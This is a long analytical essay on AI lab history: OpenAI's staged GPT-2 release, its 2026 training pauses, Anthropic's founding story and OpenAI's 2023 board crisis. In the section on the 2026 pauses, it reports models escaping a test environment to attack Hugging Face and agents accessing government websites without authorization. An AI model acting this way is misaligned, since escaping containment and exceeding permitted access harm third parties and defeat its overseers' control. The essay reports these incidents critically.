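A researcher at OpenAI might want to delay a new model because criminals could use it to write better scams, but have no proof that they would. If people at the company see the staged release of GPT-2 as an overreaction, managers can reply that OpenAI has worried needlessly before and ask for evidence of danger. If they see it as a success, the researcher can propose releasing a weaker version first, as OpenAI did in 2019, and ask managers why they would skip that step.

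Brundage thought the 2025 post encouraged the first attitude. He warned of a burden of proof under which "you need overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" before acting on a concern, and called this very dangerous for advanced AI. Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that OpenAI seemed to be offering possible justifications for future actions that might not match its past safety standards.

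The lack of known misuse can't settle the argument, because one would expect it whether GPT-2 was harmless or the delay gave people time to prepare. A better test would be what people did with the full model after November 2019, when anyone could download it. Neither side cites evidence about this in the exchange that Nolan reports. A precaution can also be reasonable even if the danger never appears, particularly when it is inexpensive. OpenAI was not selling GPT-2, so waiting nine months cost it little revenue.

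OpenAI shifted the burden of proof during 2019. In February it withheld the full model without saying what would persuade it to publish. By August it planned to publish within a few months unless its partners' findings or actual misuse changed its mind. The later stages of the release are therefore a weaker precedent for delay than Brundage's account suggests, because by then anyone who wanted to wait needed new evidence.

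OpenAI has also used the episode to support different policies. In August 2019 it expected staged release, combined with sharing models with partners, to be "a key foundation of responsible publication in AI". In 2025 it used GPT-2 to illustrate an approach it no longer followed. It presented iterative deployment as a bigger break with the past than it was, since it had already been learning from successive releases in 2019.

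### Which practices remain

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, publishing the weights of a small version and then of larger ones. It now sells access to its leading models instead, but it still gives some outsiders access first. In September 2026 it prepared to release Astra, a model that could find and exploit unknown security flaws in well-protected systems. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a small group of testers would be the first to use its advanced cybersecurity abilities, and an access program for defenders would follow.

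OpenAI's gradual rollout in 2026 resembles its 2019 partnerships but has a stronger commercial motive. The 2019 partners mostly studied how people might misuse GPT-2 or how to detect its output. In 2026 OpenAI wanted to help defenders find flaws before attackers did, but it also regarded sales for defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue (Fortune, 2026). A gradual rollout can therefore both limit misuse and build a market.

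OpenAI also still publishes safety information alongside its models. In November 2019 it released a short "model card" describing GPT-2's biases, and it now publishes longer "system cards" with test results. In 2023 it replaced the informal weighing of factors it had described in May 2019 with the Preparedness Framework, which sets thresholds for dangerous abilities and the safeguards each requires. Critics can now hold the company to a more definite standard, although OpenAI still decides whether a model has crossed a threshold.

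### The pauses of 2026

ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reports that in July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, looking for models and data that would help them complete the test. OpenAI then stopped some research while it improved security. On August 7 it also paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, because it could not rule out that the model had reached the framework's highest level of cyber risk.

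On August 18 the company disclosed a wider slowdown. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, while smaller-scale training continued. The large run restarted on August 28.

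In a second round in September, OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without authorization. On September 28 it held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

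OpenAI did not mention GPT-2 in its announcements of August 7, August 18 or September 1. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) cites more recent precedents, including the creation of the Preparedness Framework and the safeguards OpenAI introduced in June 2025 as its models became more capable in biology. On September 6, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued for "extreme caution" and for withholding further scaling when necessary. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) recalls the company's discoveries about computing power around 2017 and its reasoning research in 2023, but not the release of GPT-2.

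The simplest explanation is that the situations differed. In 2019 OpenAI delayed publishing a finished model because people might misuse it. In 2026 it also delayed training, partly because its models had acted without permission inside its own systems. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called the slowdown possibly the first public example of a leading lab slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns. GPT-2 would also have been an awkward precedent, because OpenAI had recently called its handling of that model outsized caution. OpenAI had publicly cited the episode the year before, if only briefly, so it hadn't forgotten it.

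OpenAI's conduct fits part of its 2025 post, which criticized the company's old caution but also said it might one day have to restrict a risky model to trusted users or controlled settings. The company's confidence in steady progress looks weaker now. Trager pointed out that iterative deployment works best when each system differs only slightly from the last, but Pachocki expects the next few years to bring jumps in ability at least as large as those since 2023.

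Brundage's fear about the burden of proof came only partly true. OpenAI restricted work on Astra because it could not rule out a critical danger, which put the burden on those who wanted to proceed. But it did not extend its monitoring to all reinforcement learning runs and evaluations that gave its more capable models tools until the attack on Hugging Face had shown that such a thing could happen.

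The suspicion of hype also returned. In *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Liu (2026) describes online commenters who thought the August pause might be marketing, or a respectable excuse for a training run that had gone badly. They asked what evidence an outsider could use to tell the difference.

*Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) credits OpenAI for holding back the September model but argues that a private company should not make that decision. OpenAI also made the decision itself in 2019, but outsiders could eventually examine the full GPT-2 and judge whether the fears had been reasonable. They cannot do this with a model that a lab never releases or a training run that it stops.

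## The departure from OpenAI that created Anthropic

Dario Amodei and his team at OpenAI built GPT-2 and its much larger successor, GPT-3. At the end of 2020 he left with his sister Daniela and nearly a dozen colleagues, and the group started Anthropic in 2021. Its seven co-founders include Chris Olah, who studies what happens inside AI models, and Jack Clark, who had responded on OpenAI's behalf to critics of the GPT-2 release.

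The basic facts of the departure are undisputed, but the founders' reasons are harder to establish. Those reasons matter more to Anthropic than they would to most companies. DeepMind's founding story is about a scientific goal and OpenAI's is about a nonprofit, but Anthropic's is about leaving OpenAI, so any reason the founders give for leaving is also a claim about how the two companies differ.

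The earliest public account of the departure was friendly. In a notice on December 29, 2020, OpenAI said that Amodei and several colleagues were planning a project that would probably involve more research and less product development. Altman wished them well and looked forward to collaborating. Amodei had told staff that they all shared the goal of safe AGI.

### How Amodei's explanation changed

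Anthropic gave no reason for the split in its May 2021 launch announcement. It said it had raised $124 million to make large AI systems more reliable and easier to steer and interpret. Amodei said the company would focus on research at first.

In Fortune's *Anthropic's CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023), Dario Amodei gave a reason for leaving. He described a group at OpenAI that held two beliefs more strongly than most people there. They thought models would keep improving, almost without limit, as developers used more computing power. They also thought computing power alone would not give a model good values, so developers needed to work on safety as well. "We really trusted each other and wanted to work together," he said. He did not criticize OpenAI's leaders.

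On Lex Fridman's podcast in November 2024, Amodei rejected two popular explanations, that he left because of OpenAI's deal with Microsoft or because he objected to selling AI. He noted that he had helped build and commercialize GPT-3, and said the question was how to do these things cautiously and honestly. He also said it was unproductive to argue with someone else's vision when you could pursue your own.

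Amodei was more critical in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, a public conversation in 2025. He said that OpenAI's leaders had accepted the idea that bigger models would be better, but that his group did not feel the leaders were "taking these things seriously" when it came to making powerful AI safe and controlling its use. He declined to discuss the reasons in detail.

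Later that year, he questioned the leaders' sincerity in an interview with the newsletter Big Technology. According to The Decoder, he said that people at the top made the key decisions about governance, safety studies and releases, even though he led the GPT-3 project. He said that working for someone who is dishonest and does not truly want to improve the world means contributing to "something bad".

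By June 2026, Dario Amodei was giving distrust as his main reason for leaving OpenAI. In *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked him what had happened. He said there had been valid disagreements about safety, "but that alone is not sufficient to leave", and added that people at Anthropic disagreed with him too. He said it was very hard to stay because he felt that colleagues were dishonest and did not hold the values they professed.

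Most of these differences are shifts of emphasis. In 2023 Amodei said his group believed in scaling more than most people at OpenAI did, and in 2025 he said OpenAI's leaders believed in it too. Both can be true, because the leaders were a small part of the staff. But the later version changes the story, because a belief Altman shared can't explain why anyone would leave him. Similarly, a disagreement about safety may have been necessary for the departure but not sufficient.

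In 2023, Amodei spoke of the trust among the people who left OpenAI, while his 2026 account focused on their lack of trust in the people who stayed. When Fortune asked him in 2023 why he left, he omitted what he now considers the decisive reason. The omission doesn't make the two accounts contradictory, and executives often avoid attacking a former employer in public.

His farewell remarks are the hardest to reconcile with what he says now. In 2020 he told OpenAI's staff that they had the same goal, and in 2026 he said he had doubted whether its leaders meant what they said. He may have been speaking to the staff as a whole, or being polite, especially as the two sides had been negotiating the exit through lawyers. But anyone who believes his 2026 account of what he thought in 2020 has to assume that his farewell was diplomatic.

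Amodei also had more reason to talk about distrust over time. OpenAI's board publicly questioned Altman's candor when it tried to remove him in November 2023. Before then, a similar accusation from Amodei might have sounded like a private grudge. OpenAI and Anthropic had also become direct competitors, and by Amodei's account, other companies copied Anthropic's safety policies within months, which would make it harder for Anthropic to distinguish itself by policy alone. These changes may help explain why he gave distrust more prominence, though they don't make his explanation false.

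The older account, that Amodei left over concerns about AI safety and governance, has persisted. Business Today repeated it in its report on the Bloomberg interview, even while quoting his remarks about trust.

### The Wall Street Journal's account

Keach Hagey and Berber Jin of The Wall Street Journal published a much fuller account in March 2026, which the Greek newspaper To Vima also carried. They interviewed unnamed current and former employees of both companies and people close to the leaders. By then the two companies were fighting over Pentagon contracts and preparing to go public, so people on each side had reason to make the other look bad. They also quote or describe several documents, including an email from Altman to the board.

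The tension behind the departure reportedly dates to early 2016, when Amodei and Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, disagreed about how much to tell the public about AI. It grew after Amodei joined the lab. In 2017 Musk, then OpenAI's main funder, asked for a spreadsheet listing what each employee had contributed. Between 10% and 20% of the staff of 60 then lost their jobs, including a future co-founder of Anthropic. Amodei considered the firings needlessly cruel.

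That fall, an OpenAI ethics and policy adviser suggested that the lab could help AI companies coordinate with one another and eventually with the US government. This gave Brockman the idea of raising money by selling AGI to governments. When Amodei asked which ones, Brockman said the nuclear powers on the United Nations Security Council, which include Russia and China. He wanted to avoid destabilizing the world order. OpenAI discussed the idea only briefly, but Amodei thought it close to treason and considered quitting.

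After Musk left in early 2018, Amodei agreed to stay if Altman promised that Brockman and Ilya Sutskever would not be in charge. Altman promised, but Amodei then learned that Altman had also told Brockman and Sutskever they could fire Altman if he did a bad job. Altman could technically have kept both promises, but Amodei felt that they conflicted, because being able to fire Altman gave the two a good deal of power over the organization.

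The next fight was about language models. Alec Radford, a researcher, had laid the groundwork for the GPT series, and Daniela Amodei was leading the project with him. Brockman wanted to join, but Dario, the research director, wanted to keep him out, and Daniela offered to step down rather than accept him. At a staff meeting, Dario listed his objections to Brockman, including that Radford did not want to work with him. Radford was mortified. Altman and Brockman reluctantly gave way.

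Some of the quarrels were about credit. Amodei told people that Altman played down his role. He was annoyed when Brockman discussed OpenAI's Charter on a podcast, because he thought he had contributed more to it than Brockman had. He was angry to learn that Altman and Brockman were going to meet Barack Obama without him. In November 2019 Altman told the board that Amodei, whom he was promoting to vice president of research, would get the same publicity as Brockman and Sutskever. In return, Amodei had agreed not to "denigrate" other people's projects he didn't believe in.

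A few months later, Altman accused both Amodeis of encouraging colleagues to complain about him to the board. They denied it. Altman said another executive had told him, so Daniela called the executive into the room. The executive said she had no idea what Altman was talking about. Altman then denied having said it, and the Amodeis began shouting at him. In March 2020, in a round of peer reviews that Altman had requested, Brockman accused Daniela of creating bureaucratic processes to get her own way. She rebutted him point by point.

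Towards the end of the year, Altman went to Amodei's house and asked him to stay. Amodei said he would have to report directly to the board and could not work with Brockman.

This account supports Amodei's claim that he did not invent his distrust of Altman later, because the conflicting promises and the scene with the executive date from before he left. It fits his public explanations less well. Safety hardly comes up in the quarrels over the language project, the publicity or the peer reviews. The account also portrays Amodei as skilled at office politics, securing a promotion, equal publicity and control over who worked on the most important project.

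A defender could reply that power and safety were hard to separate, since someone who expects language models to become dangerous has good reason to care about who runs the language project. His demand to report to the board fits this reading, because it would have freed him from a manager he did not trust, but it also fits an ordinary struggle for position. The defense would also excuse any attempt to gain control by someone who sincerely believed they were the safer person to have it.

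In his public explanations from 2023 to 2026, Amodei leaves out the fights with Brockman and the disputes over credit. He comes closest to mentioning them in the Bloomberg interview, when he says that market results matter more than "any drama about who left". A listener who knew about the fights might conclude that two groups had struggled over control of OpenAI and one had left, rather than that careful people had left careless ones. Still, the evidence for some of the fights comes from unnamed people recalling events from years earlier, so it is too soon to treat the omission as organizational forgetting.

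### The memo on market and public-good companies

In his last weeks at OpenAI, Amodei wrote a long memo that divided AI companies into two types. He counted OpenAI among the market companies, which expect to improve the world by building and selling useful products, eventually including AGI. A public-good company would do safety research and deal with the dangers and opportunities of AGI. He thought the ideal mix was 75% public good and 25% market.

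The memo is valuable because he wrote it at the time, before anyone knew how well either company would do. It is consistent with his telling Fridman that commercialization was not the reason for the departure, since someone who wants a company to be one-quarter commercial does not object to selling AI as such. But it suggests that the dispute was partly about how much commercial work to do, which he left out when he spoke to Fridman.

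Hagey and Jin do not say what the percentages measure. They could refer to spending, staff time, or how the company weighs its goals when these conflict, so nobody can say precisely whether Anthropic has kept to them. The company has become a large commercial business. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the document the company published before selling shares, puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion and its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion.

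Amodei's defense of this business sounds much like his old description of a market company. He told Bloomberg that most of the good AI can do involves selling it to organizations, and he mentioned curing diseases, cheaper energy, education and economic growth. In 2020 he had said that OpenAI held the same hope, that useful products would improve the world.

He also argues that a company whose business model conflicts with its values must eventually betray those values or become irrelevant. Advertising rewards a company for keeping people hooked, whereas business customers pay for reliable work, so he expects Anthropic to face fewer hard choices than a company that depends on consumers. The argument is reasonable for the harm done by addictive products, but weaker for the dangers that worried his group in 2020, because business customers may also want the most powerful model available as soon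 as possible.

### How people at OpenAI saw the split

Brockman later explained the difference between OpenAI and Anthropic by pointing to a disagreement he had with Amodei in 2016. They were at the San Francisco group house that Amodei shared with Daniela and her fiancé, Holden Karnofsky, who ran a philanthropy and later sat on OpenAI's board. Brockman argued that if AI was going to change everyone's life, its makers should tell all 300 million Americans. Amodei and Karnofsky thought it might be unwise to broadcast the boldest predictions, and Amodei preferred to tell the government first.

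Brockman concluded that the two men did not want the public to know what was happening. In this counter-story, OpenAI trusts the public and Anthropic's founders would rather keep AI among experts. It resembles Altman's later complaint about people who wanted AI "in the hands of a few trusted people". It describes the present poorly, because Amodei has since become one of the most outspoken public commentators on what AI may do to society. Like many founding stories, it gives great meaning to one conversation that seemed less important at the time.

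Other staff objected to the idea that everyone who cared about safety had left. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in a 2022 post about common misconceptions of the company that its main alignment team, excluding interpretability, had seven people at the time of the split, and that none of them was working at Anthropic. This is useful evidence against that idea, although it offers little insight into the views of the people who did leave.

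In December 2023 Hilton wrote that his main regret about the post was bringing up the split, because he had not been able to do justice to it. He had wanted to show that OpenAI could still do alignment research and thought he should have done so without mentioning Anthropic. In March 2026 he added that many of the post's claims were no longer true of OpenAI, and warned that OpenAI's leaders had a strong tendency to make misleading statements. His warning is close to Amodei's complaint, and Hilton was not among those who left to found Anthropic, but he was not describing the events of 2020.

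Altman has been milder in public. According to Bloomberg's documentary *Inside Anthropic, the $965 Billion AI Juggernaut* (2026), he has said that he mostly trusts Anthropic as a company despite his differences with it. The remark doesn't address any of Amodei's accusations.

### A reason to build more powerful models

Anthropic's founders justify starting another AI company, despite their fear of a race to build dangerous AI, with the two beliefs that Amodei described in 2023. The first is that more computing power makes models better with almost no limit, which would mean that other companies will build very powerful AI whatever Anthropic does. The second is that safety takes separate work, so it would matter whether some of the leading companies do that work. The founders concluded that they should build leading models themselves and use their position to change how others behave.

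Amodei calls this a race to the top. He told Bloomberg that it works partly by inspiring other companies, as when Google DeepMind took up research on the inner workings of models after Anthropic had done so. He also wants trustworthy companies to put pressure on untrustworthy ones by agreeing on standards that they would look bad for refusing. Big Technology reported, in a profile based on more than two dozen interviews, that he hoped Anthropic's growth would give him more influence over the industry.

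Dario Amodei says he could not change OpenAI by arguing with its leaders, so he left and is trying to change it as a competitor. His best evidence that this can work is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which links a model's dangerous abilities to required safeguards. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that other companies followed with similar policies within a few months. Those companies may have had other reasons, since governments and researchers were also asking for such policies.

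The story of the departure tends to obscure the fact that a new competitor gives every other company another reason to hurry. Amodei's group had already helped start the race by showing at OpenAI how much larger models could do. In 2026 Amodei put the chance of civilizational collapse at 10% to 25% and said that Anthropic lowers this risk more than it raises it. The case for building leading models depends on that judgment. The founders' reasons for leaving OpenAI can't support it, because they could have had excellent reasons to leave and still made the race worse by starting a company.

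OpenAI's founders had reasoned in much the same way in 2015, when they decided that someone other than Google should build AGI first. Both groups distrusted the leading lab and saw that as a reason to build the same technology. Anthropic can argue that it has behaved better since its founding, but its reason for starting was not unusual.

### The "healthy alternative"

Hagey and Jin report that people inside Anthropic describe its brand strategy as presenting the company as the "healthy alternative" to its rivals. Amodei has compared OpenAI and others to tobacco companies that knowingly sell a harmful product. He has also likened the court case between Altman and Musk to a fight between Hitler and Stalin. After Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon and OpenAI won a contract there for classified work, he told staff that OpenAI was "mendacious" and that its conduct fit a pattern he had often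 seen in Altman.

That message to staff shows how an old quarrel can affect the way people interpret a new decision. Amodei used what he remembered of Altman from before 2021 to interpret a 2026 contract. His experience is relevant, because people who have worked with someone for years often know what to expect. But he also led the company that had lost the work, and most of Anthropic's staff had never worked with Altman and could not check the comparison themselves.

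Anthropic made a narrower point in its public campaign. Its Super Bowl advertisement mocked, without naming OpenAI, the decision to put ads in a chatbot. Customers can at least check whether a chatbot shows ads, but that has little to do with the events of 2020, and a chatbot without ads could still run on a dangerous model.

"Healthy alternative" is also a relative term, so Anthropic could easily earn the label if its rivals were careless enough. This makes the tobacco analogy awkward, because tobacco companies once sold low-tar cigarettes to worried smokers as the healthier choice, even though those cigarettes were still dangerous. If powerful AI is as dangerous as Amodei thinks, people need to know whether Anthropic's models are safe enough, not just whether they are safer than OpenAI's.

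He went further at the Council on Foreign Relations, calling the two companies' history "almost a side-by-side experiment" in doing things differently. It would be a poor experiment, because there are only two companies, they hire each other's staff, and by his own account they copy each other's policies. The companies also haven't agreed on what result would show that one approach was safer. If customers prefer Claude, Anthropic's model, to ChatGPT, that mostly shows Claude is a better product.

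### Seven founders who stayed

All seven co-founders were still at Anthropic in June 2026. In *Inside Anthropic, the $965 Billion AI Juggernaut*, Amodei said it was basically the only company in the field to keep all its founders, and that this "almost never happens" at a company of its size. By contrast, co-founders Musk and Sutskever both left OpenAI.

The founders' loyalty to Anthropic is some evidence of integrity there. They had already left OpenAI because, they say, they distrusted its leaders, so their staying suggests that they have not seen anything as bad at Anthropic, which they know far better than outsiders do.

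The co-founders also have other reasons to stay. *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each of them holds about 240 million shares. *Anthropic* (Singh, 2026) reports that the company priced its shares at $83 when it sold them to the public that November, and at that price each stake is worth about $20 billion. The co-founders have promised to give most of the money away, so personal wealth may matter less to them than those figures suggest. But a founder who left would lose influence over one of the most powerful companies in the world.

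The nearly equal stakes may have helped keep the group together. Much of the fighting at OpenAI was about rank and credit, and equal ownership removes one thing to fight about. If so, the founders deserve credit for a sensible arrangement, but their loyalty partly reflects that arrangement and doesn't prove good character.

The founders chose one another because they already agreed and trusted each other, and two of them are siblings. Such a group may work well together but be slow to notice a mistake that all its members are making. The founders' loyalty to one another also does not show how the company treats a junior researcher who disagrees with them.

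Anthropic's founders now retell the story to a much wider audience. The Bloomberg documentary includes a visit to Precita Park, where the early team brought chairs and ate lunch on the grass during the pandemic. Singh describes a video call on the group's last day at OpenAI and early meetings in Daniela's backyard. These pleasant and probably accurate details make a company worth well over $1 trillion seem like a small group of friends.

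### From good motives to safe decisions

Suppose Anthropic has a new model whose safety tests give an unclear result, and OpenAI is about to release something similar. An executive argues for releasing the model and reminds colleagues that they all left OpenAI because they took safety seriously. The reminder may be a reason to believe the executive is sincere, but it doesn't help anyone interpret the tests.

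The departure is a reason to expect safe decisions from Anthropic in 2026 only if several other claims are true. The founders must have left mainly for the reasons they give, and must still hold the same values after years of commercial success. Those values must guide a company whose staff mostly joined much later. The founders must also judge technical risks well, which sincere people often fail to do. The Wall Street Journal's reporting weakens the first claim somewhat, but the others would be uncertain even if Amodei's account of 2020 were complete.

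Amodei acknowledged to Bloomberg that Anthropic faces difficult issues every day and doesn't know whether it is making the right decision. By saying that safety disagreements were not enough to make him leave, he also accepts that honest people can disagree about what is safe. If they can, Anthropic's honesty can't guarantee that its choices are safe, and some of the choices he opposed at OpenAI may have been reasonable.

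He also admitted in Fortune (2025) that Anthropic was under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" and made things harder for itself by doing more for safety than other companies. *Anthropic was supposed to be a 'safe' alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes him as struggling to balance the founding mission with that pressure. By November 2026 the company was losing allies in the safety movement that had helped to create it, according to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026).

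Anthropic's actions since 2021 are better evidence of its culture than its founders' reasons for leaving OpenAI. At the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei said that the company had delayed releasing the first Claude and had funded research into the inner workings of its models for about four years before that research had any commercial value. Schein counts how leaders allocate resources among the primary mechanisms for embedding culture. Both examples would count in Anthropic's favor even if its founders had left OpenAI purely out of ambition.

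If Amodei is right about Altman, capable people worked for years under a leader whose stated values they came to doubt, and their only good remedy was to leave. Any company that took this seriously would want checks that work even when its leaders are not trustworthy. Anthropic has built one, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company and can elect a majority of its directors.

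But the founders have kept much of the power. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company they control has 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally, including the election of the remaining directors. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Anthropic's safety therefore still depends heavily on the character of the people who left OpenAI, and outside investors and new employees have to take much of that on faith.

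## OpenAI's board crisis of November 2023

Nearly three years after Amodei's group left OpenAI, its board lost trust in Altman and dismissed him, but he was back within five days. The main events are well documented, but the people involved still disagree about why the board acted and why it failed. OpenAI had promised that its nonprofit board would put the mission ahead of investors, and the crisis was the clearest test of that promise.

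### Five days

On Thursday, November 16, 2023, four directors signed a document dismissing Altman. They were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. They told Altman by video call on Friday and announced it right afterwards. In the announcement, OpenAI (2023) wrote that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples.

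Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Greg Brockman, whom the directors had removed as chairman, resigned the same day. Three others, including research director Jakub Pachocki, also resigned that day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023).

Murati soon tried to bring Altman back. On Sunday the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, and said that removing Altman was "the only path to advance and defend the mission of OpenAI". While trying to resolve the crisis, directors also spoke to Dario Amodei about merging OpenAI with Anthropic under his leadership. According to Daily Sabah, a former OpenAI executive later testified that the board considered a merger "extremely briefly", but news of the idea infuriated many employees.

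Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, offered to hire everyone at OpenAI to work under Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter to the board threatening to accept. Counts differ. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) gives more than 750 signers, and Fortune (2025) gives 770. Murati signed first, and by Monday morning Sutskever had signed too, although he had voted to dismiss Altman. On Tuesday the board agreed to rehire Altman and Brockman.

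OpenAI employees wrote in an open letter that the process by which the board fired Altman "has jeopardized all of this work and undermined our mission and company". Both sides appealed to the founding mission, the board to justify removing Altman and the employees to call for his return.

### The review that OpenAI summarized

The directors hardly explained themselves during the crisis. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who sympathizes with them, attributes this partly to legal fears and calls it a fatal mistake. He adds in *OpenAI #10* that Altman's side was meanwhile telling the press its own version.

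The first official explanation came in March 2024 from the board's new directors. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board as part of Altman's return, had chosen the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. Its lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. OODA Loop (2024) noted that OpenAI published a short summary but kept the full report private. Taylor and Summers had a reason to hope for a mild result, because a finding that Altman had to go would have restarted the crisis they had joined the board to end.

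OpenAI's summary of WilmerHale's review is more favorable to the old board than many people remember. According to the summary, WilmerHale concluded that the November 17 announcement had accurately described the board's decision and reasons, and that the board had acted within its "broad discretion". WilmerHale also found that the directors had moved too fast, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman respond, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

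That last finding is weaker than it may sound, because a board can properly dismiss a chief executive for conduct that falls well short of requiring dismissal. OpenAI said in the summary that the directors had acted for the reason they gave, but not whether Altman had in fact been candid.

OpenAI also reported that the board's decision to fire Sam Altman did not arise from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. This finding made it easier to treat the crisis as a failed relationship that new directors could repair, rather than as a warning about how OpenAI released its models. Testimony two years later made it harder to separate the question of trust from that of safety.

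### What the witnesses added

Toner was the first member of the old board to give a fuller account, saying on a TED podcast in May 2024 that Altman had misled the board (Fortune, 2024). She was no longer involved in the negotiations by then, though she had her own decision to defend. The allegations that have since emerged concern the company's safety processes, Altman's ownership of OpenAI's startup fund, and product launches, including that of ChatGPT.

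Most of the sworn evidence became public in spring 2026, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Witnesses could be punished for lying and had to answer hostile questions, but Musk's lawyers chose much of what the jury heard.

McCauley had believed that OpenAI's structure would resist pressure from investors, but she explained that it could do so only if the company's leaders kept the directors informed. By 2023, she testified, "we had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". She also described a "toxic culture" in which others copied Altman's dishonesty, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

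Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports Sutskever's testimony that he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year before the decision. He had set them out for the directors in a 52-page memo. He is an awkward witness for either side, because he wrote the case against Altman, voted to dismiss him, and within days said he regretted it.

Murati gave the most specific evidence. She testified that Altman once told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal board that reviewed models before release. When asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she said "no" (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*). Under cross-examination, Altman denied misleading her or the other three.

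If Murati is right, the old board's loss of trust was closely connected to safety. If a chief executive falsely tells a colleague that a model doesn't need a safety review, the directors can no longer rely on being told when a review has happened, even if the model turns out to be harmless. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model proved safe. Musk's side paid him $1,500 an hour, and he assumed that its version of the facts was correct, but his point about oversight does not depend on who paid him.

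Murati described her concerns as "completely management related" and said that she had wanted Altman to stay and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification. She testified that "OpenAI was at catastrophic risk of falling apart" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Her concerns about Altman are compatible with wanting him to stay, since a leader can be both untrustworthy and very hard to replace. But she helped create the risk she described. The risk was that staff would leave for Microsoft, and her name was at the top of the letter threatening this.

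Toner, who judged Murati harshly, testified that Murati's conversations with the directors had been a significant factor in their decision, but that Murati seemed uninterested in telling her own team this. Murati would not support the dismissal until the board had made it look legitimate, and in Toner's words, "she didn't realize that she was the wind". Employees who signed the letter on Monday therefore did not know that Murati, its first signer, had supplied part of the case against Altman.

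By some accounts, Murati gave Sutskever screenshots and other material for his memo, and Toner said that Murati and Sutskever had strengthened the board's existing concerns. Agreement among these witnesses is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if each had reached the same view alone. But Murati described a conversation she took part in, and the directors had their own grievances about what Altman had told them.

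In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz of The New Yorker drew on older memos by Sutskever and by Amodei, who had left OpenAI in 2020. They found in the memos "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations", according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026). People quoted in a magazine are not under oath, and both memo writers now run companies that compete with OpenAI. But they wrote the memos while they worked at OpenAI, so their criticism predates the competition.

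### Altman's versions

Altman gave his fullest account in *Reflections*, a January 2025 post on his blog. He called the episode "a big failure of governance by well-meaning people, myself included" and recalled that nobody could get satisfactory answers about what had happened or why. He wrote that he had learned the importance of a board with "diverse viewpoints and broad experience", and that people had since built a stronger system of governance.

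Altman was more revealing in an interview with Bloomberg Businessweek that month, which Mowshowitz quotes at length. He said that he had objected to what he saw as conflicts of interest among some directors, and that they disliked how he had tried to "get them off the board". His blog post omits this, and many readers would draw a different lesson from it, because a failure of governance sounds like a faulty arrangement that nobody in particular caused. A chief executive trying to remove the people who oversee him is a more familiar problem, and experienced directors are only a partial remedy for it. The omission is not organizational forgetting, however, because Altman discussed the matter publicly.

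In the interview, Altman also praised the old directors for acting on "misplaced but genuine conviction" about the danger of AGI. This is generous, but it turns a dispute about his honesty into one about their beliefs. It also conflicts with OpenAI's summary of the WilmerHale review, which ruled out worries about safety or the pace of development as the cause of his firing. Mowshowitz, a critic of Altman, agrees with the review on this, and argues in *OpenAI #12* that Altman's allies spread a false story that let them blame people who fear AI might get out of control.

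Altman expressed more regret in April 2026, after The New Yorker's investigation appeared and someone threw a Molotov cocktail at his house. He called the article "inflammatory" but wrote that he was not proud of his fear of conflict or of how he had behaved towards the previous board, Kotova reports.

A month later, at the trial, Altman had reason to describe the board's power differently. He had once said on a podcast that the board had the legal ability to fire him but "in practice it didn't quite work", and called this "its own kind of governance failure". Musk's side could use the remark to suggest that the nonprofit had no real control. Altman clarified under questioning by OpenAI's lawyer that the outgoing board had fired him, rehired him and appointed a new board, according to California Insider. That is true, but the board rehired him because the staff were about to leave, which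 does not show much control.

### "The blip"

People inside OpenAI call the crisis "the Blip", Dupré reports. The word implies that Altman's leadership was normal and the board's decision was a brief interruption. People often give light nicknames to frightening experiences, so the name doesn't prove that anyone meant to play the crisis down. But a new employee who hears only the nickname would not guess that the directors had spent months worrying about whether they could believe their chief executive.

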